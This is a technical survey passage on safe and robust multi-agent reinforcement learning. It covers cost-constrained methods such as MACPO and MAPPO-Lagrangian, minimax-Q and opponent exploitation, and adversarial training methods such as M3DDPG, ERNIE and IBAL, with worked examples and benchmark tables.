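In the two-agent game, suppose the partner joins with probability 0.9 and each failed plan counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.05 failures per game. An agent that always attempts the plan fails 0.1 times per game on average, so with η = 120 the Lagrange multiplier rises by 6 each round, from 0 to 18 after three rounds. The plan is then worth 7 − 1.8 = 5.2, still more than the safe option's 5. After the next round the multiplier is 24 and the plan is worth only 4.6, so the agent plays safe. With no failures, the multiplier falls back to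 18 and the agent attempts the plan again. It keeps alternating, averaging 0.05 failures and a return of 6 per game, which is the best any policy can do within the limit.

The agent is indifferent at a penalty of 20 per failure, which is also the rate at which loosening the limit raises the achievable return. Loosening it from 0.05 to 0.06 failures would raise the return by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

A single agent can replace the alternation with one policy that attempts the plan with probability one half. For single-agent problems, Altman's duality theorem shows that the right Lagrange multiplier recovers the value of the constrained optimum. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) uses the theorem to motivate its multiplier updates but claims no such guarantee for neural networks trained on partial observations.

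*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) points out that when the agents in a team choose their actions independently, the best policy under the best penalty weight can still miss the constrained optimum. Suppose both agents in the game are learning, and each successful joint plan drains a battery that the team is allowed to use in only half its games. If a shared coin flip decides when they both attempt the plan, they can stay within the limit and get 7.5 each. Without one, random choices would often leave one agent attempting the plan alone, and the best they can do within the limit is always to play safe, for 5 each. Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help, because the team does best by always joining the plan until the weight passes a certain threshold, and then by never joining.

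### Updating one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) proposed two algorithms for teams whose agents share a reward but have individual cost limits. An agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Other agents affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car can run a red light, and the resulting traffic can endanger others further on.

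The first algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one after another in random order, because separate improvements can cancel out. For example, if two robots in a doorway both learn at once to give way, neither goes through, but if one learns first, the other can learn to go ahead.

Each update uses advantages, which measure how much more return or cost an action leads to than the policy's average in that state. The first agent looks for a policy with a higher return advantage, assuming that the others keep their old policies. Each later agent does the same, but takes into account the new policies of the agents before it. The joint advantage is exactly the sum of these successive advantages, so if no agent's step lowers the return, neither does the combined step. Each agent also stays within a trust region, a cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new policies.

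The safety part of the proof is a bound on each agent's new expected cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change from the agent's own new policy + ν × (sum of all agents' divergences),

with ν = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the agent's largest cost advantage in absolute value and each divergence is the largest over all states. The last term covers the harm that everyone's changes might do by leading the team into different states. Before an agent updates, the algorithm works out how much room the others still have under their limits and shrinks the trust region to fit. Gu and colleagues prove that the expected return then never falls from one iteration to the next and that expected costs never exceed their limits. The safety proof needs a starting policy that is already within the limits.

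This proof permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, ν is 39,600, so an agent with one unit of cost to spare can tolerate a total divergence of about 0.000025. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Gu and colleagues allowed each agent 0.0065, more than 250 times as much, and measured it as an average over sampled states instead of the maximum over all states. The practical algorithm also replaces the return and cost with linear approximations, estimates both from samples, and gives each agent only its own observations, whereas the proof assumes the full state. If an update still breaks a limit, a recovery step lowers the cost, ignoring reward.

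The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, penalises cost using a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the return advantage, then applies MAPPO's usual update, which clips large policy changes. The published pseudocode resets λ to zero for every agent in every iteration, and the experiments allowed five steps to adjust it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too few early in training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the method does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

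### What the limits cost in reward

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In one task, a four-legged "ant" walked down a corridor and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came within 1.8 metres of a wall or fell over. Both algorithms brought costs close to zero, even when they started from unsafe policies, while three unconstrained methods kept breaking the limits. Neither constrained method exceeded the reward of HAPPO, one of the unconstrained three, on any task, but MAPPO-Lagrangian achieved a higher reward than unconstrained MAPPO on the ant tasks.

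Gu and colleagues published these results as curves. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for related tasks, in which robots earn reward by moving fast and incur costs when they exceed a speed limit. The table shows rewards as a percentage of MAPPO's and costs as a multiple of the permitted cost of 25 per episode.

| Robot (agents × joints) | MAPPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
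|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2×4) | 35.8 | 57% | 0.00 | 51% | 0.14 |
| Ant (4×2) | 38.0 | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah (2×3) | 39.0 | 35% | 0.01 | 49% | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah (6×1) | 39.2 | 28% | 0.02 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Hopper (3×1) | 22.6 | 47% | 0.00 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Humanoid (two agents) | 6.3 | 54% | 0.84 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Walker (2×3) | 23.0 | 60% | 0.01 | 27% | 1.21 |

MACPO, the algorithm with the theorem, ended above the limit on four of the seven robots. MAPPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on all seven, but on six of them it used 2% of its allowance or less. Its rewards therefore probably overstate how much the limit reduces reward, since an agent that solved the problem exactly would use its full speeding allowance. MAPPO's reward is also a high baseline, because MAPPO achieved it by speeding.

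A low cost can also mean that the agents have learned very little. Shmueli and Shperberg ran the same two algorithms on similar tasks for a million steps and found costs near zero because the robots had not yet learned to move. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains the agents mostly inside a learned simulator of the environment. On the two-agent HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 2,527 at a cost of 16.6, while MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 791 at a cost of 0.2. Even with ten times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian overtook CA-MAMBA on only one of three robots.

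### Breaking the limit while learning

The penalty weight rises only after the agents have exceeded the cost limit. On one ant task, CA-MAMBA's average cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps, more than three times the limit, before ending at 17.4. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit as long as the penalty weight grows slower than linearly, but the proof does not bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit.

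Training in a simulator leads to fewer real violations, but the simulator's predictions of harm can be wrong. In 17 of 18 runs, CA-MAMBA's simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred, by about a third in the two settings reported in most detail. The algorithm therefore uses the cost of real episodes to set the weight of its cost penalty.

Shmueli and Shperberg also tested fixed weights on the cost in a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, with a limit of zero casualties. At a weight of 1, cost and return count equally in the policy update. If an episode ends with enemies still alive, the cost also includes the team's own survivors.

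| Price | Cost per battle (maximum 8) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A moderate penalty helped the team win, much as risk aversion helped RiskQ, but at a penalty of 5 the agents avoided combat and never won. They exceeded the limit of zero at every penalty tested. In 12 battles with looser limits, CA-MAMBA met the limit in five after 100,000 steps, and MAPPO-Lagrangian met it in eight after five million.

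### Who is responsible for a shared violation

Gu and colleagues give each agent its own cost limit, but many harms come from the team as a whole. If the agents' costs add up and no agent affects another's state, a single Lagrange multiplier can divide a shared limit among them. Each agent incurs cost only where the extra return outweighs that cost times the multiplier, without needing to know what the others are doing. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies this case.

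Safety is harder to enforce when the harm comes from the agents' combined actions. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing a package past an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the package touches the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, all three change course and the package stops moving.

Their method uses a simulator to calculate how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed the episode's safety margin. The method then divides each new cost among the robots in proportion to these sensitivities. If the sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1 and the violation worsens by 0.3, the robots receive costs of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.3. The weight on the safety cost still responds to the undivided team cost.

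| Method | Package delivered | Package never too close to the obstacle | Both | Traffic: trips completed | Traffic: time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

The traffic columns are relative to MAPPO and come from a simulated city in which cars from six districts pass through a congested centre. The package results are for one obstacle. With three, SafeDiSTL delivered the package safely in only 3.5% of episodes, which was still the best result of the four.

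Zheng and colleagues also ran their method with equal blame, which isolates the effect of how the cost is divided. In the one-obstacle package task, the best version with equal blame delivered safely in 5.6% of episodes, against 35.6% for SafeDiSTL. But in the traffic task, one version with equal blame completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, more than SafeDiSTL did, and spent 0.5% as much time over the limit as MAPPO. Careful attribution seems to matter most when the agents need to do different things. The sensitivities measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot steering the package away from the obstacle can receive a large share of the blame.

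### Limits on the tail, and filters on actions

A CVaR constraint limits the rare disasters that a constraint on average cost would allow. The usual training method combines a Lagrange multiplier with the threshold formula for CVaR. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains the policy, the multiplier and one auxiliary variable together. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reviews other single-agent versions. One assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which can fail when extreme costs are common. Two others avoid that assumption or use an upper bound, but need fresh data from the current policy. All of these methods must estimate the tail from the few episodes that fall in it. In a team, the tail of a shared cost is also hard to split among the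 agents, for the same reason that the tail of returns was hard to split in RiskQ.

None of these methods stops an agent from taking a dangerous action during training. An action filter, or shield, does so by checking each action before the agent carries it out and substituting another if a safety model predicts a violation. Because the filter works during both training and deployment, it can prevent violations that would otherwise be penalised only after they happened.

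One common design uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and may shrink only gradually. Suppose two cars are 10 metres further apart than they need to be for braking, and this margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step. If a car's chosen acceleration would cut the margin to 5 metres, the filter substitutes the closest action that leaves 8. The margin never becomes negative as long as the model of the cars is right and a permitted action always exists.

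Both conditions are harder to meet with several agents. The margin depends on what both cars do, so a filter in one car needs an assumption about the other. If each assumes the worst, both may stop and never restart. Allowing each to use up half of the permitted 2 metres means they can keep moving, but only if both have the filter. Gu and colleagues object that such filters need specific assumptions about the environment's dynamics, and Shmueli and Shperberg note that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its safety model. In the two-agent game, a filter that tolerates no risk of failure would block the joint plan and leave the agent with 5.

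### Choosing the limit

A limit is easiest to choose when it has a physical meaning. *Optimal CO2 storage management considering safety constraints in multi-stakeholder multi-site CCS projects* (2025) limits the pressure in an underground reservoir so that the rock above it does not fracture. Zheng and colleagues set their traffic limit at about 8,786 cars, the point at which congestion reduces the flow through the centre to one car per second. Unlike the entropic parameter τ, such limits can be defended without deciding how many trips a traffic jam is worth, and they stay the same if the rewards are rescaled.

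Where harm comes in degrees, a limit can be as arbitrary as a risk weight. In the StarCraft battles, for example, there is no obvious way to decide how many casualties are acceptable, and if no policy can meet the chosen limit, the penalty keeps rising. A limit also ignores the size of the reward. If the joint plan's reward were 1,000 instead of 10, a limit of 0.05 failures would still allow the agent to attempt it only half the time, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty of 20 per failure would attempt it every time.

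Whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost also depends on how the other agents behave. The agent that attempts the joint plan half the time meets its limit exactly if its partner joins 90% of the time. If the partner joins only 80% of the time, the same policy fails an average of 0.1 times per game, which is twice the limit.

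## From minimax-Q to attacked teams: training against the worst behaviour of others

An agent can avoid guessing how its partners will behave by choosing the policy with the highest expected return when the other agents do whatever hurts it most. Game theorists call this a security strategy, and the expected return it guarantees is the security value. In the two-agent game, the security strategy is to play safe, which guarantees a return of 5.

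That seems wasteful when the partner would also gain by joining. Worst-case reasoning makes more sense in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers first turned it into a learning algorithm for such games.

### Minimax-Q

Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), added the opponent's action o to the table. After each step, the agent moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

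Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a, o) + β (r + γV(s′)).

Here β is the learning rate, r is the reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. In ordinary Q-learning, a state's value is its highest entry in the table. In Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, it is

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a.

The agent finds π by solving a small linear programme for the state it has just left. It looks for the largest number v such that its expected value is at least v against every action the opponent might take. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, there are three such conditions:

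- against rock: π(paper) − π(scissors) ≥ v
- against paper: π(scissors) − π(rock) ≥ v
- against scissors: π(rock) − π(paper) ≥ v

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3v, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. Playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees exactly 0, while any fixed move guarantees only −1. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, a deterministic policy is enough and the agent can skip the linear programme.

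Once the table is accurate, the policy earns at least V(s) on average against any opponent, even one that knows the policy. Littman tested this on a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. A player who walks into the other loses the ball, so a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block the attacker forever. He trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze each one and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it.

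| Algorithm | Training opponent | Wins against a hand-built player | Wins against its challenger | Games finished against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 48.1% | 35.0% | 6,500 |
| Minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% | 7,200 |
| Q-learning | random player | 26.1% | 0% | 11,300 |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% | 8,600 |

The Q-learners never won a game against their challengers, because their policies were deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Minimax-Q won fewer than half its games against its challengers. A true security strategy would have won half, so minimax-Q had not converged after a million steps. Littman attributes the 76.3% in the last row to luck, because that policy's defence happened to be perfectly suited to the hand-built player. Without the games against challengers,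 that policy would have looked like the best of the four.

The last column gives an idea of how much a policy loses by guarding against the worst opponent. All four policies won more than 99% of their games against the random player, but the Q-learner that had trained against that player finished many more games in the same 100,000 steps. Rewards were discounted, so faster goals were worth more.

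Littman argued that if an agent keeps adapting to its opponent, a devious opponent could lead it to learn a poor policy and then exploit that policy.

### Exploiting an opponent and being exploited

In rock-paper-scissors, we can calculate more exactly how much average payoff an agent gives up by guarding against the worst case. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The uniform mix still averages 0, but paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An agent that moves a fraction λ of its play from the uniform mix to paper gains 0.25λ on average. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses λ on average. This worst-case loss, relative to the security value, is the policy's exploitability.

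The agent can do better than risking four points for each point gained if it takes the extra weight for paper entirely from scissors and keeps playing rock a third of the time. Moving a probability of 0.1 this way gains 0.05 and risks 0.1, or two points risked for each point gained. Once it no longer plays scissors, it has to take weight from rock, and each further point gained adds eight points of risk.

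| Rock, paper, scissors | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/9, 7/9, 1/9 (λ = 2/3) | 0.167 | −0.667 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a way to choose a point on this trade-off. A restricted Nash response is the agent's best strategy against an opponent that follows a predicted strategy with probability q and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. In this example, the agent should play the uniform mix if q is below 2/3, the mix in the third row if q is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if q is above 8/9. In two-player Texas hold'em, restricted Nash responses were much less exploitable than best responses to the predicted opponent, and still profited from that opponent's weaknesses.

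Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) allows the agent to risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. In plain rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can't make such mistakes against the uniform mix, because every move earns the same. If the opponent also has a fourth move that loses 1 to everything, the agent gains 1 each time the opponent uses that move against the uniform mix. The agent can then play paper outright for one round without its expected total falling below 0. In experiments on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the most aggressive safe strategies earned significantly more than equilibrium play alone, and all the safe strategies did better than an unsafe best response when the opponent was strong and changed its play.

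### M3DDPG: every other agent moves against the learner

Minimax-Q needs a table entry for every pair of actions in every state, which is impossible for a robot whose motors can take any setting in a range. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the table with neural networks. Its algorithm, M3DDPG, extends the earlier MADDPG, in which each agent's policy chooses an action based on that agent's own observation. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the agent's return from all agents' observations and actions.

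M3DDPG trains the critic towards a pessimistic target. For agent i it is

y = rᵢ + γ min over a′₋ᵢ of Qᵢ(x′, a′ᵢ, a′₋ᵢ),

where x′ stands for the next observations, a′ᵢ for the agent's own next action and a′₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The policy then learns to maximise this pessimistic estimate.

Finding the exact minimum of a neural network's output is intractable, so the algorithm approximates it with one gradient step. It starts from the action that each other agent would choose and moves it a short distance κ in the direction that lowers agent i's estimated return fastest:

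aⱼ ← aⱼ − κ gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖, where gⱼ is the gradient of Qᵢ with respect to aⱼ.

This changes the meaning of the objective considerably. Suppose the partner in the joint plan can choose any level of effort from 0 to 1, and the plan pays 30 × effort − 20, which gives 10 at full effort and −20 at none, as before. The true minimum is −20, so an agent that maximises it should never join. If the partner normally makes a full effort and κ = 0.1, the algorithm lowers that effort only to 0.9, so the plan is worth 7 and the agent joins. The agent stops joining once κ passes 1/6, as it would with an uncertainty set of the same radius.

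At κ = 0, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. If κ is too large, the agents may fail to learn at all. Li, Wu and colleagues tested κ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and still saw unstable training in some hard environments. They suspected that a step of fixed length could overwhelm a small action, so they also tried scaling the step to the size of the action.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four simple two-dimensional games, each with a team and one adversary. In a predator-prey game, three slow agents chased a faster one around obstacles. In every game, the team scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG adversary, and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG adversary. The researchers then froze each team and trained a new adversary to minimise the team's reward, as Littman had done with his challengers. M3DDPG teams did better than MADDPG teams in all four games. The paper reports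 these results only as charts. The test also gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, since a better adversary might do more damage.

Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step explores only the locally worst behaviour, so an opponent with a very different strategy may still beat their agents. *ROMAX* (2021) makes the same criticism and instead uses a convex relaxation to bound the worst case. The adversary also depends on the critic, so if the critic's estimates are wrong for rarely taken actions, the gradient may point towards harmless actions.

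### ERNIE: policies that change little when the input does

An agent can also fail because it misperceives what the others are doing. M3DDPG does not model such errors, as *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) points out. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, address them by making policies smooth. A policy has smoothness L if changing its input by a distance d changes its action probabilities by at most Ld in total. They prove that, if every reward is between −1 and 1 and an attacker can shift each input by at most ε, the attack changes the policy's value by no more than

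2Lε/(1 − γ)².

This holds whether or not the environment is smooth, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000Lε, while values can range only from −100 to 100. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless Lε is below 0.01.

Making a policy smoother can also lower its value. Bukharin and colleagues prove that when rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, some smooth policy has a value close to the optimum. However, halving the permitted loss of value doubles their bound on L, and with it the possible damage from an attack.

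Their training method, ERNIE, adds a penalty to an existing algorithm's loss function:

penalty = λ × the average over observations o of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o)).

D measures the difference between two outputs, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike M3DDPG's adversary, this adversary tries to change the agent's behaviour whether or not the change does harm. It therefore does not need an accurate critic, but the penalty discourages the agent from reacting sharply to small but important changes in its input.

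Adversarial training tends to be unstable because the policy and the attacker keep adjusting to each other. Two rock-paper-scissors players cycle in the same way if each always counters the other's last move. Bukharin and colleagues reduce this problem by treating training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. When ERNIE updates the policy, it calculates how the update would change the attacker's next few gradient steps. This version outperformed the ordinary one in both traffic settings where they compared the two.

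ERNIE-A, a variant for attacks on actions, penalises the largest change in the team's estimated value that an attacker could cause by altering the actions of up to K agents. Altering one agent's action at a time was enough to improve robustness.

In the main experiment, four agents controlled the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. They trained without disturbances and were then tested with sensor noise and with different car speeds, traffic flows and road layouts. ERNIE's reward was more stable across these changes than the unprotected algorithm's. Training with random noise helped against noisy sensors but did poorly when the cars' speed changed. In another test, an attacker changed the action of a randomly chosen traffic light 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A earned a higher reward than the two baselines.

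Bukharin and colleagues also trained each algorithm from ten different starting points. The best runs were equally good for all algorithms, and ERNIE's advantage came from having fewer bad runs.

### One hostile agent, identity unknown

M3DDPG treats all the other agents as hostile, including teammates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, argue that this makes policies too conservative, since an adversary is unlikely to control every agent. In a Byzantine failure, a component may behave in any way, and the others don't know which component has failed. In the paper's model, an attacker picks one agent at the start of each episode and controls all its actions until the episode ends.

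Each agent keeps a belief about who is hostile and updates it by Bayes' rule from what it has observed. The team's objective is

max over π of E_θ [ min over π̂ of V_θ(π, π̂) ],

where θ records which agents are hostile, π̂ is the attacker's policy, and the expectation uses the current belief. Each agent can therefore cooperate with teammates it trusts and guard against one it suspects. M3DDPG corresponds to certainty that everyone else is hostile.

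Suppose our agent plays the two-agent game ten times with the same partner, who is hostile with probability 0.1. A loyal partner always joins. An agent that always expects hostility plays safe and gets 50 in total. One that always joins gets 100 with a loyal partner and −200 with a partner who never joins, an average of 70. An agent that joins until its partner first fails to join, and then plays safe, gets at least −20 + 9 × 5 = 25 with a hostile partner, so it averages at least 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 25 = 92.5. A hostile partner cannot do more damage by joining for a few rounds first, because the agent earns 10 in each of those rounds.

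Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes on, a policy that updates its beliefs does at least as well against the worst-case attacker as one that acts on its initial belief. They also show that the best policy may have to randomize its actions. Their method outperformed earlier ones in a matrix game, a foraging game and StarCraft.

### Attacking a team's coordination

A team can also fail because its members lose track of each other, even if none of them is hostile. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains teams against this failure. Its method, IBAL, randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each episode. It then tries to reduce the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much one group's observations and actions reveal about the other group's actions.

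The attacker zeroes out the parts of an agent's observation that reveal most about the other group. In a StarCraft battle with eight marines on each side, where an agent observes 80 numbers, it can zero out 35 of them. With a certain probability, it also replaces some agents' actions with those that reveal least about what the other group is doing, which often means retreating. The attacker does not depend on value estimates, because it does not try to minimise the team's return. Lee and colleagues found that attackers that minimised estimated value often made units move back and forth, because QMIX's estimates can be unreliable for actions other than the best one.

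The table gives win rates for the eight-marine battle. All the methods are based on QMIX and trained for ten million steps.

| Training method | No attack | Shifted observations | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no attacks | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Shifted observations | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| ERNIE | 96.9% | 90.7% | 26.7% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
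| WALL | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

At each step, the observation attack shifts one randomly chosen unit's observations in the direction that lowers its estimated value. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the Wolfpack attack, which disrupts one unit and then others, such as those whose policies change most in response. It also introduced WALL, a defence trained against the Wolfpack attack.

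In each of the three attack columns, the best method is the one that trained on that attack. The last column is a fairer comparison because no method trained with disabled units. IBAL had the highest win rate there on all six maps, by 11 to 73 percentage points. Its agents had probably learned not to rely too much on any one teammate. In the eight-marine battle, healthier units moved forward to hold the line when an ally became vulnerable. On another map, the medical unit sometimes retreated under attack, and injured units learned to go to it for healing before returning to the fight.

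ERNIE helped against small shifts in observations but did slightly worse than plain QMIX when the attack broke up the team. Its penalty covers only small changes to the input, and losing sight of several teammates is a large one. The same pattern appears with single agents. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust single-agent algorithms under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

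IBAL's protection against attacks did not lower the team's win rate when there was no attack. In a version of StarCraft with random units and starting positions, IBAL won 78.1% of one type of battle without attacks, against 60.9% for QMIX. In rock-paper-scissors, more protection always meant less profit because the agent was already choosing the best available policy for each level of risk. QMIX's policies were not optimal, so training under attack could improve both protection and the win rate without attacks.

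The price was mostly training time. QMIX took 47 hours on average, IBAL 56, and WALL about 100.

### How much power to give the adversary

An unlimited adversary can make agents timid, and it can also make learning impossible. If every teammate may be hostile at every moment, an attempt at the joint plan is worth −20 however well the agent does its part, so the agent gets no signal that one attempt was better than another. Every method designed for teams therefore limits the adversary.

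| Method | Agents affected | Size of the change | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | the single opponent | any action | every step |
| M3DDPG | all other agents | actions move by about κ | every step |
| ERNIE | every agent's observations | at most ε | throughout training |
| ERNIE-A | up to K agents, usually one | any action | throughout training |
| Byzantine model | one, chosen at the start of the episode | any action | every step of the episode |
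| IBAL | actions: up to half the team; observations: both groups | blanks a fixed number of inputs; any action | observations at every step, actions at random |

In a single round of the joint plan, limiting the size of an attack can have the same effect as limiting its frequency. A partner who makes 10% less effort lowers the plan's value from 10 to 7, and so does one who stays away at random 10% of the time. Over ten rounds, the timing of attacks also matters. If an attacker strikes in each round independently with probability 0.1, the agent cannot learn anything from a failure, and always joining earns 70 on average. If the attacker controls the partner for the whole episode with probability 0.1, the average number of attacked rounds is still one, but the agent can stop joining after the first failure and earn 92.5 on average.

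Lee and colleagues found that attacks could be too weak or too strong, whichever property of the attack they varied. On a map with five units per side, attacking the actions of at most one unit worked best, while with eight marines the team could still learn when the attacker targeted up to four. Blanking out too few observations gave little protection, but blanking out too many prevented the team from learning a good policy. The best minimum attack rate was one agent per step on average. IBAL increases the maximum attack probability by 10% whenever the team's win rate reaches 80%, so attacks become more frequent only as the team learns to handle them.

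A penalty can replace a fixed limit on the adversary, as it did for the adversary in entropic risk. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a penalty for single agents, with an objective that weighs the damage from a disturbance against its size. The adversary then has no reason to use a large disturbance if a smaller one does nearly as much harm.

These limits all still allow behaviour that a real partner would never show. A teammate trying to help might arrive late or misunderstand a signal, but it is unlikely to search for the most damaging action. SRPO, a method for cooperative agents, therefore keeps the adversary close to the partner's actual policy.

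## Robust Markov games: planning for a wrong model of the environment

Agents can also fail because the environment differs from the model they trained on, even when everyone behaves as expected. In a game, a small error in the model can change which behaviour is an equilibrium. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fisherman and officers who try to stop illegal fishing. The state counts the fisherman's punishments, and he loses his licence at 100. One parameter of the environment is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. Under the equilibrium learned in city B, he ends up with no punishments, while under the one learned in city A, he loses his licence. In a robust version of the game, the equilibrium stays consistent across the two cities.

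In a robust Markov game, each agent judges a joint policy π by its robust value over an uncertainty set U_i of transition models:

V_i(π) = min over P in U_i of E[R_i], when the agents follow π and the environment follows P.

All the sets surround the same nominal model, usually a simulator, but each agent can have its own radius ρ_i.

*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) traces the idea to Aghassi and Bertsimas, who in 2006 developed robust game theory for one-shot games with uncertain payoffs. Kardeş and colleagues introduced robust stochastic games with discounted rewards in 2011 and proved that equilibria exist. In 2020, Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought the approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning. They defined a robust Nash equilibrium and proposed a Q-learning algorithm that converges under certain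 conditions.

### One worst-case step by hand

Most results in this field measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of ρ, the adversary does the most harm by moving a total probability of ρ from the best next states to the worst one.

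Suppose both agents in the two-agent game join, but the equipment fails one time in ten. The next state is "success", worth 10, with probability 0.9, or "failure", worth −20, with probability 0.1. The expected value is 7. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves probability 0.1 from success to failure, and the value falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

This calculation is a robust backup, and it is the only new part of the robust Bellman equation:

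V_i,h(s) = E over a of { r_i(s, a) + min over p in U_i(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_i,h+1(s′) }.

Here h is the current step, the joint action a comes from the policy π, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An agent can compute its robust value one step at a time, working backward from the last step, as in ordinary planning.

Unlike the CVaR and entropic adversaries, the total-variation adversary can send agents to states that the nominal model never reaches. It can do this after any action, including the safe one. The safe action normally leads to a state worth 5. If the adversary moves 0.1 of that probability to failure, the safe action is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5. The robust agent therefore still prefers the joint plan, which is worth 4.

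When only the partner's joining probability could fall, the safe action kept its value of 5, so the agent abandoned the plan once ρ passed 0.067. With a total-variation ball around every action, the agent abandons it only once ρ passes 0.4. If a designer knows that one action is reliable, using the same radius for every action discards that information and can make the agent take more risk than intended.

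### An adversary that chooses separately everywhere

The recursion works because the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses transition probabilities independently for each step, state and joint action. Without this condition, even single-agent robust planning can be NP-hard (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*).

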